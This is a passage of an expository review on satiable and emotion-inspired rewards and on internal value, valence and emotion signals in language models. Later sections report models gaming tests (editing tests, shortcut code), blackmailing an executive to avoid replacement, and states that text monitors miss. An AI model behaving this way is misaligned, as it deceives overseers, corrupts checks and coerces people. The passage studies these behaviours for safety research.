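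Every robot had the fear and safety inputs, including the ones that failed, so the experiment shows that those inputs weren't enough, but it can't show how much they helped. The clock, which few people would call an emotion, made the biggest difference.

### What recent work has tested

Researchers still borrow ideas from research on emotion. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) draws on studies of phobias and of how people learn and unlearn fear, as well as on earlier work in reinforcement learning.

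 The survey by Li and colleagues covers a wider range of designs, but only a few of its examples include a comparison with a system that lacked the emotional component:

| What emotion was added to | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A memory network that groups events partly by emotion | The same kind of network without emotion | Accuracy of 51.1% against 46.1% on one dataset, and 89.3% against 80.0% on another |
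| A language model's search through a character's memories | Search without emotional matching | Full personality type correct in 50% of cases, up from 37.5% |
| A robot's route planning | Planning without emotion | Different speeds and completion times |
| A robot's manner during an assembly task, with apologies | A neutral robot | People found it more personable, but the task took longer |

The clearest gains came on tests about emotion or personality, where information about emotion is part of the answer, so they don't show that an emotional state helps an agent repair software or manage a warehouse. The route planner behaved differently, but not necessarily better.

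Much of the remaining work proposes ideas without testing them. Li and colleagues suggest combining human feedback with rewards from the environment and letting the mixture adapt to different cultures, but they don't test such a system. They also describe robots that move more cautiously as their batteries run down, and call this "anxiety-like". A robot that simply factored in a penalty for running out of power would do the same. Jin's 2026 account likewise describes emotions in Soar but doesn't test whether they improve it.

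### Whether the emotional names add anything

Most of the signals that helped have an ordinary engineering name:

| Emotional name | What the program computes | Engineering name |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity or novelty | How long ago the agent last took this action here | Exploration bonus |
| Fear | Probability of disaster within a few steps | Risk penalty |
| Dissatisfaction | Reward minus a standard | Exploration bonus |
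| Fear in the evolved robots | Number of recent mistakes | Memory of the current situation |

Changing the emotion names in these programs would not change how they run, but psychology may have helped researchers decide what to try. Intrinsic fear is the best example, because its separate, lasting memory of danger solved a problem that a larger penalty had not. Still, an engineer could have reached the same design by asking how to stop a network from forgetting rare events. Another approach to try would be keeping disasters permanently in the agent's ordinary store of experience.

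Emotion names can also mislead readers by suggesting effects that nobody built in. Lipton and colleagues' agent tended to learn faster, but its fear only lowers the value of certain states. Nothing in the design makes it watch more closely or drop its other goals, as a frightened animal would.

### From grids to large systems

A small simulation can prove that something is possible. The bird in the corridors refutes the belief that rewarding exactly what one wants always works best. Small simulations can also show why a different reward can work better, since an experimenter can change one of the agent's limits at a time and see when the benefit disappears.

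These experiments can't supply reward values for a large system. The best thirst penalty was 0.04 because of the grid's size, the agent's lifespan and how quickly thirst returned. The search is also hard to scale. Giving each of the 3,240 candidate rewards in that experiment a single lifetime takes 243 million steps, which is little computation when the agent is a small table of values. With a large language model, every candidate would need its own training run. A designer could test a handful of rewards on small models first, but because the best reward depends on an agent's limits, the best one for a small model may be wrong for a larger one.

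The grid experiments also leave out the hardest part of the problem, measuring success. Fitness in them was the number of meals eaten, which the program could count exactly. The designer of a coding agent has only substitutes for success, such as the number of tests that pass. A search over thousands of rewards would favour whichever one trained the agent to pass the most tests, even if the agent did so by altering them. The reward hacking would then occur in the search for a reward rather than in the agent. To catch this, the designer has to judge the winning agents by something that neither the reward search nor the agent's training could optimize, such as a careful reading of the code they wrote.

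## Rewards that satiate

The simulated bird in the corridors earned as much reward for its four-hundredth worm as for its first. A real bird stops eating when it is full. Its body keeps food, water, temperature and other quantities near target levels, which biologists call homeostasis, and either too much or too little can harm it. Some researchers want to give AI agents rewards that work the same way. They hope that an agent that has had enough will have no reason to do anything drastic.

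### Reward as a shrinking distance

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define reward as progress towards the targets. They combine the gaps between all the levels and their targets into a single drive, D, and the reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces that drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

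In a simple version, the drive is the sum of the squared gaps. If food and water both have a target of 10,

D = (10 − food)² + (10 − water)²

Suppose an agent starts with a food level of 4 and a water level of 9, and each meal adds 3 units of food:

| | Food | Water | Drive | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 9 | 37 | |
| After the first meal | 7 | 9 | 10 | 27 |
| After the second meal | 10 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
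| After the third meal | 13 | 9 | 10 | −9 |

The three meals are identical, but the second gives one-third as much reward as the first, and the last gives a negative reward. The agent therefore learns to stop eating without a separate rule. It needs its own internal levels as input, because the value of a meal depends on them.

Squaring also makes the agent balance its needs. At the start, one unit of water would earn only 1 point, so the agent should eat first. After two meals, the water would still earn 1 point but another meal would lose it 9, so it should drink. If the gaps were 6 for food and 5 for water, a unit of food would earn 11 and a unit of water 9, and the agent would soon alternate between them. If every unit of food or water earned one point, the agent could earn just as much without ever drinking.

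In this version hunger doesn't change the value of a drink. It can in Keramati and Gutkin's general formula, which raises each gap to a power n, adds the results and takes the m-th root of the sum. With n = 3 and m = 2, closing a water gap of 1 is worth 1 point to a well-fed animal but only about 0.03 to one with a food gap of 6. Real needs also compete in this way. For example, calcium deprivation reduces an animal's appetite for phosphorus, and hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

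### When collecting reward means staying near the targets

An agent that earns reward for getting closer to its targets gains no net reward by starving itself before a meal. As with potential-based shaping, it loses as much reward by becoming hungrier as it later regains by eating.

Keramati and Gutkin prove a stronger result. If the discount factor γ is below 1, the plan that earns the highest return is also the plan with the smallest discounted total of drive. Writing D₀ for the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on for the drive after each step, the return works out as

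return = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent cannot change D₀, so it can increase its return only by keeping the later drives small. Two routes lead from a drive of 37 to 0, one through 10 and the other through 100. With γ = 0.9, the first yields a return of 36 and the second 27. With γ = 1, both yield 37, so the agent has no reason to avoid the second route, even though that detour might kill it.

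Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals must discount future rewards to stay stable, and they offer this as a reason animals discount at all. The conclusion depends on their definition of reward. An agent that received a penalty equal to its drive at every step would avoid the detour even without discounting. Designers of agents for long tasks may prefer this definition because they tend to set γ close to 1. At γ = 0.999, the difference between the two routes shrinks from 9 points to 0.09, which an agent could easily miss among chance variations in its reward.

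### Rats that warm up in advance

Alcohol lowers a rat's body temperature. In a 1980 experiment, researchers gave rats a distinctive cue before each daily injection of alcohol, and over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the rats got the cue but no alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in anticipation of the drop.

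A thermostat can't warm up early like this, because it reacts only once the temperature is off target. Older drive theories also had trouble explaining this, because the rat seems to move away from its target temperature on purpose. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, the early warming is worthwhile because it reduces the total deviation over the following day. Their simulated agent also learned to warm up early, though its only options were to warm up or do nothing.

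A second experiment, from 1969, separated the reward of drinking from its effect on thirst. Thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenter then disconnected that key and introduced a yellow one, which delivered water to the mouth in one group and directly to the stomach in the other. The first group switched to the yellow key and pecked it until they were no longer thirsty. The second group never switched to it, although the water would have relieved their thirst equally well. When animals got water by both routes, they stopped after the same total amount, whatever the proportions.

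Keramati and Gutkin explain this by supposing that the brain calculates reward from taste, which is available at once, while satiation depends on what the body has absorbed. An animal that waited for digestion would struggle to tell which action had helped. This would also explain why animals seek out saccharin, a sweetener with no calories.

Other researchers have built on the theory. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* extends it to explain how the body's state changes values the brain has already learned. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies it to dopamine and the appetite for salt. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies it to eating over long periods.

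### The case for safety, and agents that failed to learn it

The return formula gives a reason to think that rewards that satiate are safer. Drive is never negative, so an agent that starts 37 points from its targets can never earn more than 37. Seizing a warehouse full of food would earn it no more than two meals and a drink. An agent with an unlimited reward, by contrast, can always gain by acquiring more. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) argues on similar grounds that bounded objectives lower the stakes and so reduce the incentive for extreme actions.

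The argument assumes that the agent has learned what "enough" means. Pihlakas tested this in a small grid world with a walkable area of 5 by 5 squares. In one task more food was always better. In others the agent lost points for having too little food or too much, and sometimes had to manage water and collect gold and silver as well. Standard learning algorithms trained for about a million steps in each of 100 trials, and Pihlakas then tested them on episodes of 400 steps. GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI, had one practice episode and one test episode per task. The table gives average scores when the layout changed between episodes. DQN is a common algorithm that learns action values with a neural network, and its column shows the best of three versions:

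| Task | Random moves | DQN | GPT-4o mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited food | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Food with a target | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Food and water with targets | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
| The same, plus gold and silver | −176.47 | −173.47 | −167.60 | 16.82 |

DQN and the language model performed almost perfectly when more was better, but about as badly as random movement when the food had a target. The handwritten rules show that the tasks were solvable. Keeping the layout fixed helped DQN only a little. The totals don't distinguish starving from overeating, so they are evidence that the agents failed to regulate their eating, but not necessarily that they were greedy. Averages can also hide rare failures. Pihlakas mentions cases where DQN did notably well in 95 percent of trials and failed badly in the rest.

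### Language models that ran past the target

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) removed the grid, so a model only had to choose how much to consume. It tested GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in ten trials of 100 steps on each task. At every step, the model received its current levels and rewards as text and replied with an amount. The levels also fluctuated randomly, and a model that consumed too much could only wait for them to fall.

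With one level to regulate, both models mostly succeeded. With two independent levels, both repeatedly drove one far beyond its target. In another task the model divided up to 10 units a step between two resources, each worth less the more it had already collected. The best plan was to keep them about equal, but both models tended to put everything into one. A prompt that recommended balance helped without ending the failures. The logs include these runs:

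| Model and task | Course of the run | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, two targets of 100 | Regulated both levels for about 40 steps, then kept adding to B | A is 5 above target, B is 227 above |
| GPT-4o mini, two targets of 100 | Raised its intake of B by 5 at almost every step from step 31, up to 325 | A is 3 above target, B is 10,978 above |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, two resources | Took only A from step 11 | 1,076 of A, 154 of B |
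| GPT-4o mini, two resources, told to balance | Took only B from step 6 | 125 of A, 1,105 of B |

Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose such runs to illustrate the failures and give no overall failure rates. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that averages would hide the pattern, because the trouble starts at different steps and a run that overshoots on A offsets one that overshoots on B. They report that some trials went well to the end, but models that started to run away usually did not recover. Without a failure rate, nobody can use these results to compare models or measure improvement.

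In the runs with two targets, GPT-4o mini kept A under control while B rose sharply, so it had not simply lost track of the task. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several causes. The model may have acquired a general habit of maximizing, or it may have been copying the pattern of its own recent answers, for example by following 20, 25, 30 with 35. They note that the task doesn't require the message history, so an experimenter could delete it and show the model only its current levels. If the runaway consumption stopped, copying would be the likelier explanation.

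Neither model had been trained on these rewards, which appeared only as text in the conversation. *BioBlue* therefore tests whether a model can pursue a satiable goal that somebody gives it, and provides little evidence about what training on such goals would produce. Both models also date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones. For an agent that buys supplies or rents computers, a designer can put the limit in ordinary code, as the handwritten rules did, instead of relying on the model to stop when it has enough.

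### Tampering, wrong targets and excessive caution

An agent can hack a satiable reward by changing the reading it depends on. If the agent in the first example could set its food and water readings to 10, it would collect all 37 points at once, compared with 36 by the better honest route. A coding agent with a target of zero failing tests can meet that target by deleting the tests. In *BioBlue*, the models could affect their levels only through what they consumed, so the results don't show whether they would hack the reward this way.

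Limiting the reward helps deter tampering. If tampering can gain at most 37 points and the designer catches it one time in ten, a penalty above 370 points makes tampering a loss on average. When the possible gain is unlimited, no fixed penalty is sure to be large enough. But even with a limit, the designer has to catch some of the tampering, and the agent must not be able to alter the penalty.

A satiable reward also doesn't correct a badly chosen target. A heating system that aims for 30°C will make a house uncomfortable, though it will at least stop at 30. An impossible target is worse, because the reward never satiates. If the boiler can't get the house above 25°C, the system will run it at full power all winter, and other goals will suffer.

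Excessive caution is harder to deal with, because the squared distance limits an agent's gains but not its losses. Suppose an agent must keep exactly 100 parts in a bin and there is a 1 percent chance that someone will steal them all. The expected penalty is 0.01 × 100², or 100 points. To remove that risk, the agent would accept being up to 10 units off target on something else, since 10² is also 100. It might lock the warehouse or count the parts all night. Keramati and Gutkin count this aversion to risk among the theory's successes, because animals also prefer a steady supply to a variable one.

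Designers can allow a range around the target within which deviations carry no penalty, as *BioBlue* does. The agent then has no reason to act over one missing part, but it still has reason to guard against losing all 100. Designers can also cap the penalty, but beyond the cap the agent has no reason to prevent further damage. Or they can penalize effort. Critics point out that the agent could then write a second program without that penalty and let it guard the bin. Defenders reply that an agent with several goals should count the harm its helper does to its other goals. That works only if the designer has listed everything the helper might harm, which is as hard as specifying the reward itself.

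Some goals have no natural target. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their theory doesn't yet cover social rewards or the pleasure of novelty. For money and similar goals, Pihlakas uses diminishing returns, so each extra coin is worth less, though never nothing. An agent rewarded for every surprise may watch random static forever. Tiwari (2025), in *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)*, instead proposes a set point for curiosity. The agent would act more randomly when its surprise is low and less randomly when it is high.

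### Why animals overeat

Animals' hunger can be satiated, but they still overeat when food is rich and easy to get. Keramati and Gutkin model this by adding a bonus, T, for tasty food, which the animal receives however full it is. They show that when the model uses the squared distance from the target, the bonus has the same effect as raising the target by T/2K, where K is the nourishment in each portion.

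In the first example, a bonus of 12 would turn the third meal's −9 into +3, so the agent would eat it. A fourth meal would earn −15 even with the bonus, so the agent would stop after three. The bonus has moved its target from 10 to 12. If the same bonus came with snacks of 1 unit, the target would rise to 16. Effort lowers the target. If the effort of getting each portion subtracts c points, the target moves by (T − c)/2K, so food that is tasty and easy to get raises it most.

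A designer could make the same mistake by adding a small bonus to a satiable goal. Suppose a monitoring agent should send about ten alerts a day, and its designer also gives it a few points whenever a user clicks on one. Each alert adds little to the day's total but can earn extra points, so the agent will settle well above ten. It will still stop at some number, whereas an agent that earned points only for clicks would keep sending alerts.

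## Signals of progress inside language models

A target level defines when an agent has enough, but an agent on a long task also needs to estimate whether its current approach will reach that level. Sutskever thought that a language model might learn to do something like this from its training text. In 2026, several research groups looked inside models and found signals that rise when work is going well and fall when it is going badly. Some of these signals also affect whether the model continues.

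### Finding a direction and testing it

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. A pattern across all of these numbers may represent a concept, though a single number rarely has an obvious meaning.

To find that pattern, researchers collect two sets of texts that differ in the concept, average the activations at one layer over each set, and subtract:

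direction = average for the first set − average for the second set

Suppose a layer had only three activations, which averaged (5, 1, 2) for cheerful texts and (1, 1, 5) for gloomy ones. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction (4, 0, −3), which has a length of 5. We score a new text by multiplying each of its activations by the matching number in the direction, adding the results and dividing by 5. A text with activations (4, 1, 2) scores +2, and one with (2, 1, 5) scores −1.4.

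The subtraction removes what the two sets of texts share but keeps every difference between them, so if the cheerful texts were also shorter, the direction would partly represent length.

A good score shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. Researchers test this by steering:

new activations = old activations + α × direction

Here α (alpha) sets the strength, and a negative α reverses the direction. Alex Turner describes an early experiment on a network trained to find cheese in mazes. The researchers recorded the network's activations in the same maze with and without cheese. When they subtracted the difference between the two recordings as the network ran, it ignored the cheese.

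A direction that can be read in a model may not change the model's output. Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, found a direction for valence that could be read in several families of models. Adding it to steer the models changed the output of Llama and Mistral models, but not of Qwen or Gemma models. Steering is mainly useful for testing what a direction does, and is a fairly poor way to control a model. When Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared control methods on two small Gemma models, written instructions worked better than all the others.

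### The value axis

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for a direction that represents how likely a model's current approach is to succeed. They studied Qwen3-8B, a small open model, using 300 guessing games. In each game, a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives only +1 or −1 after each attempt. Eventually the player works out the rule and satisfies it every time after that. To control when this happens, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write the player's turns in Qwen's style.

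The value axis is the average activation after a paragraph earns its point minus the average activation before, taken over all the games. The calculation uses the first paragraph after the discovery. For example, if that paragraph reads "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it," it earns its point at the dash.

With 25 new rules, the axis separated the two parts of the paragraph with an AUROC above 0.95 in the best layers. AUROC is the probability that a random token from the later part scores higher than a random token from the earlier part, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the successful part always comes second, and an axis that partly measured position in the paragraph would also do well. The tests on other tasks are therefore more informative:

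| Task | Reading on the axis | Steering up | Steering down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging its own answer to a competition maths problem | Higher when the model calls the answer correct | Calls more answers correct | Calls fewer correct |
| Solving the problem | Drops sharply just before the model backtracks | Backtracks less | Backtracks more |
| Writing code | Higher for correct code than for corrupted code | Fewer lines and comments | Longer code with rambling comments |

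Backtracking here means writing a phrase such as "Wait" or "Actually", which happened in 1,584 of 4,550 attempts. The effects reversed when the researchers asked whether an answer was incorrect rather than whether it was correct, so the axis is not simply a bias towards the word "yes".

The signal has a weakness on code, because at least part of it reflects how normal the code looks. When the researchers corrupted programs in four ways, the axis responded most to shuffled lines and next most to variable names cut to a single letter. Such names are ugly but should not stop a program from working, yet the axis responded to them more than to logical bugs or syntax errors.

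Steering up also doesn't make the model more skilful. In one example from Jiang and colleagues, the model has to write a program that checks whether sorting parts of one string can turn it into another. The programs it wrote with upward steering, downward steering and no steering differ in length, but all three are wrong. Each would output that sorting can't turn "21" into "12".

### A favourite word and unrelated code

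Jiang and colleagues then tested whether training could change the signal. They made 50 copies of the model and trained each to pick one arbitrary word, such as "accordion", from a short list. They used direct preference optimization, which takes pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely. This method makes no reference to the value axis, but after training, the word each copy was trained to pick had the highest reading on the list in 36 percent of trials, up from 21 percent. In ordinary sentences, that word's reading rose about 25 times as much as those of other words.

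Next they gave 20 of these models 225 coding problems and asked them to use the favourite word in the names of functions and variables. The models wrote fewer lines, comments and type hints (notes on what kind of data a function expects), as if steered towards high value. Other words had no such effect. Models trained to avoid a word did the opposite when they had to use it.

A variable's name changed how confidently the model wrote, even though a name is no evidence that a program works. In one printed example, about ants walking off a plank, the program named after the favourite word "vase" measured each ant's distance to the wrong end. The longer program, named after "candle", measured it correctly. Jiang and colleagues counted lines and comments, not errors, so this example does not establish that favourite words cause mistakes.

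This is the paper's most important result for long tasks. Developers train coding agents to prefer certain libraries, formats and phrasings. If those preferences raise the signal too, an agent may explain and check its work least where its habits are strongest, and hundreds of later steps may depend on that work. Designers can run more tests when the signal is low, but they should not skip tests because it is high.

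Other kinds of training also changed the signal. Practice on one set of maths or science questions raised the reading for new questions of the same kind, much as it might raise a person's confidence, but not for a harder maths test. A larger model trained to recognize tests had higher readings during them than in ordinary use. If a designer set an alarm threshold using such a model's test results, the alarm would go off too often after release.

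### Reward in a neutral maze

In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) tried to find out what reward does when nothing in the task is pleasant or unpleasant. They trained several models to move through a grid of emoji that had no good or bad associations. One emoji gave a positive reward, one gave a negative reward, and a third gave a tiny penalty. At each step the model received its position and the four neighbouring symbols as text, and replied with a compass direction.

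The researchers then extracted one direction for paths that ended on the rewarded emoji and another for paths that ended on the punished one. The two were nearly opposite. The subtraction makes this more likely, because each group is part of the other's comparison set. But the directions were still opposite when the researchers compared each group only with paths that ended on the neutral emoji.

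Outside the maze, steering with the punishment direction made the model describe itself more negatively, become less sure of its answers and refuse more requests. On maths problems, it got stuck repeatedly announcing a mistake and then withdrawing the correction. The reward direction had the opposite effects. Both directions also worked in models that had never been trained on the maze.

Han and colleagues conclude that training made use of something the model already had, a running judgement of whether its goals are being met. They call this functional welfare and make no claim about experience. The effects largely remained when they trained the models on example moves instead of rewards, so the axis is not specific to reinforcement learning. Their results suggest that even a narrow reward could affect a model's caution and confidence on unrelated work, so a designer who adds a new reward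 should test for changes in both.

In *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), the philosopher Iwan Williams examines this study and two others. He notes that in the maths tests, the researchers read the axis just after telling the model whether it was right. Those readings show that the axis responds to feedback, but not that it would respond to an error the model hadn't been told about.

### Neurons that track value and surprise

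A direction can involve every number in a layer. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, tested whether a few of those numbers, which they call neurons, are enough to predict if the model will eventually answer correctly. They trained a small separate network, called a probe, to make this prediction from the activations, then removed the inputs it used least. The probe still worked with fewer than 1 percent of the neurons left, and the researchers named these value neurons.

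A second probe estimated prediction errors. To calculate the true errors, the researchers stopped the model after each paragraph of reasoning and had it finish the problem many times. If 2 of 10 continuations succeed before a paragraph and 7 of 10 succeed after it, the error is +0.5, ignoring discounting. A small set of neurons again carried most of the information. One of these "dopamine neurons" peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a logical mistake.

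These signals could help with the problem of delayed reward. In one experiment, each of three models wrote four versions of each paragraph, and a program kept the one with the highest predicted error. Accuracy on a maths test averaged 72.3 percent, compared with 66.1 percent when the program chose at random. The program used the signal only to select paragraphs. If developers trained a model to raise the signal, the model might learn to produce the activity without making progress.

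The signal predicts success only weakly before the answer begins. At that point, value neurons had an average AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.62 for question length alone. By the end of the answer, their AUROC was mostly above 0.8.

Xu and colleagues also set the value neurons in one layer to zero. In layer 2 of a 7-billion-parameter model, this cut the maths score from 75.2 to 37.0 percent, while zeroing the same number of random neurons left it at 77.0. Factual recall barely changed. Doing the same in layer 5 cut the maths score to 1.2 percent, which looks more like broken reasoning than a poor estimate of success. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, partly because the chosen neurons may overlap with neurons that have unusually large activations and may matter for other reasons.

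### When "good" and "true" share an axis

Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, asked a 14-billion-parameter model whether it supported or opposed statements on contested topics. They then calculated the direction along which its activations varied most, rather than comparing two contrasting sets. That direction closely matched the model's choices. It also separated positive words from negative ones, and true statements about the order of the alphabet from false ones. They named this direction the valence-assent axis because it combines "this is good" with "I agree".

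Steering along this axis changed the model's reasoning as well as its answers. When steered to accept that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, the model wrote that "i" comes before "h" and reasoned correctly from that false premise. On a question about toads and frogs, it cited their differences when steered towards "no" and their biological relationship when steered towards "yes". Stronger steering against the truth produced more such arguments in all eight models tested, the largest with 72 billion parameters.

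An agent that is too confident in its plan might therefore skip a check and also write a fluent justification that could convince a person monitoring its reasoning. Lu and colleagues produced the effect artificially, so they did not measure how often it happens in normal use. They expect the axis to matter little in plain calculation, where the model does not have to accept or reject anything.

### How far the axes agree

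The geometry does not support treating value, welfare and valence as a single signal, although the names suggest one. Researchers compare two directions by their cosine, which is 1 if they are identical, 0 if at right angles and −1 if opposite. Williams reports a cosine of only +0.12 between the maze axis and the main positive-to-negative axis of the emotion vectors, a set of directions that Anthropic found in a separate study. A move of one unit along either axis is therefore a move of only 0.12 units along the other. This weak link is probably not chance, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually have a cosine much closer to zero.

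Even one method can give unrelated directions at different layers. In Qwen3-8B, the value directions from layers before and after layer 13 are nearly at right angles. Jiang and colleagues also built a second axis from the same games by comparing whole paragraphs from before and after the first +1. Steering a listed word along this second axis increased how often the model chose it from 37.7 to 44.1 percent, while steering it along the value axis did not make the model choose it more often. The second axis seems to measure how good a thing is, while the value axis seems to measure how well the model's own answer is going.

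Lu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.995 between their axis and one for factual truth. This figure measures whether the two axes rank the same statements in the same order, so it need not conflict with these results. Different measurements can give the same ranking, as height and shoe size would for two parents and their small children.

A single axis may also hold only part of the information about valence. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) reports that removing a valence axis from a small Qwen model's activations barely affected how well a retrained probe could distinguish positive from negative reviews, with AUROC falling from 0.909 to 0.907. A developer who deletes a direction for distress may leave nearly all the information about distress in place.

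### Compared with mood and interrupts

The value and welfare axes resemble mood in that one general estimate applies to many kinds of work and influences whether to persist or try something else. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, connect such states to Carver and Scheier's theory that feelings reflect the speed of progress. They expect these states to be more useful in longer tasks, because an agent must decide after each setback whether to continue, change its approach, ask for help or stop. Williams suggests that the welfare axis might represent the value of persisting compared with switching, but considers the evidence insufficient.

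The drop before backtracking looks a little like Simon's interrupt. But his interrupt lets a more urgent goal take over, while a model that writes "Wait" usually continues with the same problem. Detecting an error in a calculation is a different task from detecting that something else is more urgent.

Animals' moods evolved in bodies that could starve or be eaten, whereas a language model probably acquired these signals by learning to predict text in which people describe success, failure and doubt. Mood also appears to change what people learn from a reward, but in the maze study the training procedure used the reward to adjust the model directly, and Williams finds no evidence that the welfare axis played any part in that learning.

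To work like a mood, valence in a model also has to last. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) describes steering a model while it processed a passage and then stopping. Traces of the steering remained in the model's cache, its stored record of earlier activations, and shifted later choices even when the visible text showed no sign of the steering. A model can therefore carry valence forward within a conversation, at least after researchers have induced it.

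States that arise naturally seem weaker. Jhaveri and colleagues repeatedly rejected the answers of Gemma 3, an open model from Google. The frustration in its replies, as rated by another model, grew with each rejection but fell almost to zero after one neutral message. Its scores on a questionnaire about negative feelings stayed elevated, so the evidence on whether anything persisted is mixed.

None of the three studies that Williams examined tested for the other signs of mood. An animal in a bad mood is more likely to treat an ambiguous cue as a warning, and people in a bad mood recall more bad events. Researchers could make an agent fail at one task, remove the record of that task from the visible text, and then give the agent an ambiguous error message in an unrelated task. If it interprets the message more pessimistically than an agent that has just succeeded, something like a mood has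 carried over.

For now, a designer can't count on these signals to preserve a lesson throughout a long task, so an agent that discovers a common cause of delays should write it down somewhere it will look again.

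## Emotion-like states and reward hacking in language models

A coding agent that can't make its tests pass honestly can keep trying, report the problem, or make the tests pass in a way its user didn't intend. In 2026, several groups looked inside language models for states that make this cheating more likely. Some resemble emotions, and others resemble the signals of progress that affect whether a model backtracks.

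### Desperation in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (April 2026). They listed 171 words for emotions and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each word, about a character experiencing that emotion. They averaged the model's activations over each emotion's stories, skipping the first 49 tokens because the emotion might not yet be apparent, and subtracted the average across all the emotions. Finally, they removed patterns that also varied in emotionally neutral conversations, which left one direction per emotion.

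The directions respond to more than emotional vocabulary. When a user reported taking Tylenol and asked for advice, the reading for "afraid" rose with the dose and the reading for "calm" fell, although only the number in the message changed. The directions also affect choices. The researchers had the model choose between pairs of 64 activities and scored each activity with the Elo system, which is used to rank chess players. Steering towards "blissful" as the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, enough to raise an even chance of being chosen to 77 percent. Steering towards "hostile" lowered the score by 303 points, enough to reduce an even chance to 15 percent.

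Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), the company's summary of the study, describes how the model cheated on a task that required it to write a function that sums a list of numbers in an impossibly short time. Its first solution was correct but too slow. After further failures, it noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property and wrote a shortcut that works only for such lists. The reading for "desperate" was low during the first attempt, rose after each failure, jumped when the model considered cheating, and fell once the tests passed.

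Steering experiments showed that the "desperate" direction can cause cheating as well as accompany it. On a set of similar tasks, steering towards "desperate" increased reward hacking and steering towards "calm" reduced it. Jhaveri and colleagues report an increase from 5 to 70 percent. In another test, an early version of the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced. It blackmailed an executive 22 percent of the time without steering, more often when steered towards "desperate" and less often when steered towards "calm".

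Unpleasant emotions had different effects. Reducing "nervous" increased blackmail, perhaps because it removed some hesitation. Moderate "anger" also increased blackmail, but strong anger made the model reveal the executive's affair to the whole company, so it lost its leverage. A designer who suppressed every negative state might therefore also remove some caution.

The model's writing did not reliably reveal its emotion-like state. When the researchers reduced "calm", the model cheated and wrote outbursts in capital letters. When they increased "desperate", cheating rose just as much, but the reasoning sometimes read as composed and methodical. A monitor that reads only the text could miss such a state.

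Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that the model feels anything, and they found no emotional state that persists in its activity. The readings follow the emotion relevant to the text the model is processing or about to write, so when it writes a story, they follow the character's emotion. The model can look back at earlier parts of the conversation, so a run of failures can affect later steps without a lasting mood.

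Sofroniew and colleagues trace these states to learning to predict human text, which is likely where the signals of progress come from too. Developers then train the model to play the character of an assistant. A model steered toward desperation may cut corners partly because desperate characters do so in the text it learned from.

### A direction for a task going badly

In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for a state closer to a judgement about the work. They used three open models: Qwen3.6-27B from Alibaba, GPT-OSS-20B from OpenAI and Gemma-4-31B from Google. Each model wrote stories in which one of 50 tasks, such as merging code or tuning a piano, was going either well or badly. The stories had to show this through facts alone, without emotional words or a verdict on how the task was going. None of the stories involved cheating. The researchers subtracted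 the average activations for the good stories from those for the bad ones and called the result "task badness".

To check what the direction measures, they showed each model a failed test followed by a sentence giving the number of failures so far and the number of seconds the test took. The reading rose with the number of failures, levelling off at around ten, but not with the number of seconds.

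They then followed Qwen through ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks with tests that contradict each other. The instructions forbid changing the tests, so the right response is to report the problem. The researchers compared 48 runs in which Qwen edited a test with 48 in which it failed honestly, and expressed each reading as a percentage of the overall size of the model's activations:

| Stage of the run | Runs that cheated | Runs that failed honestly |
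|---|---|---|
| Change over the ten turns before the first edit | 3.8% to 6.1% | Rise of 0.2 points |
| Last three turns | 0.8% | 5.6% |

Honest runs have no first edit, so the researchers aligned them to the turn at which cheating typically began. The two groups' readings diverged about five turns before the edit. In the cheating runs, the reading peaked at about 6.5 percent just after the edit, while the model was reasoning about changing files it had been told to leave alone.

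Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues interpret the later fall in the reading as relief from pressure. A simpler explanation is that the direction tracks reports of failure, which stop once the model has changed the tests. Either way, the reading falls after the model cheats much as it would after an honest success.

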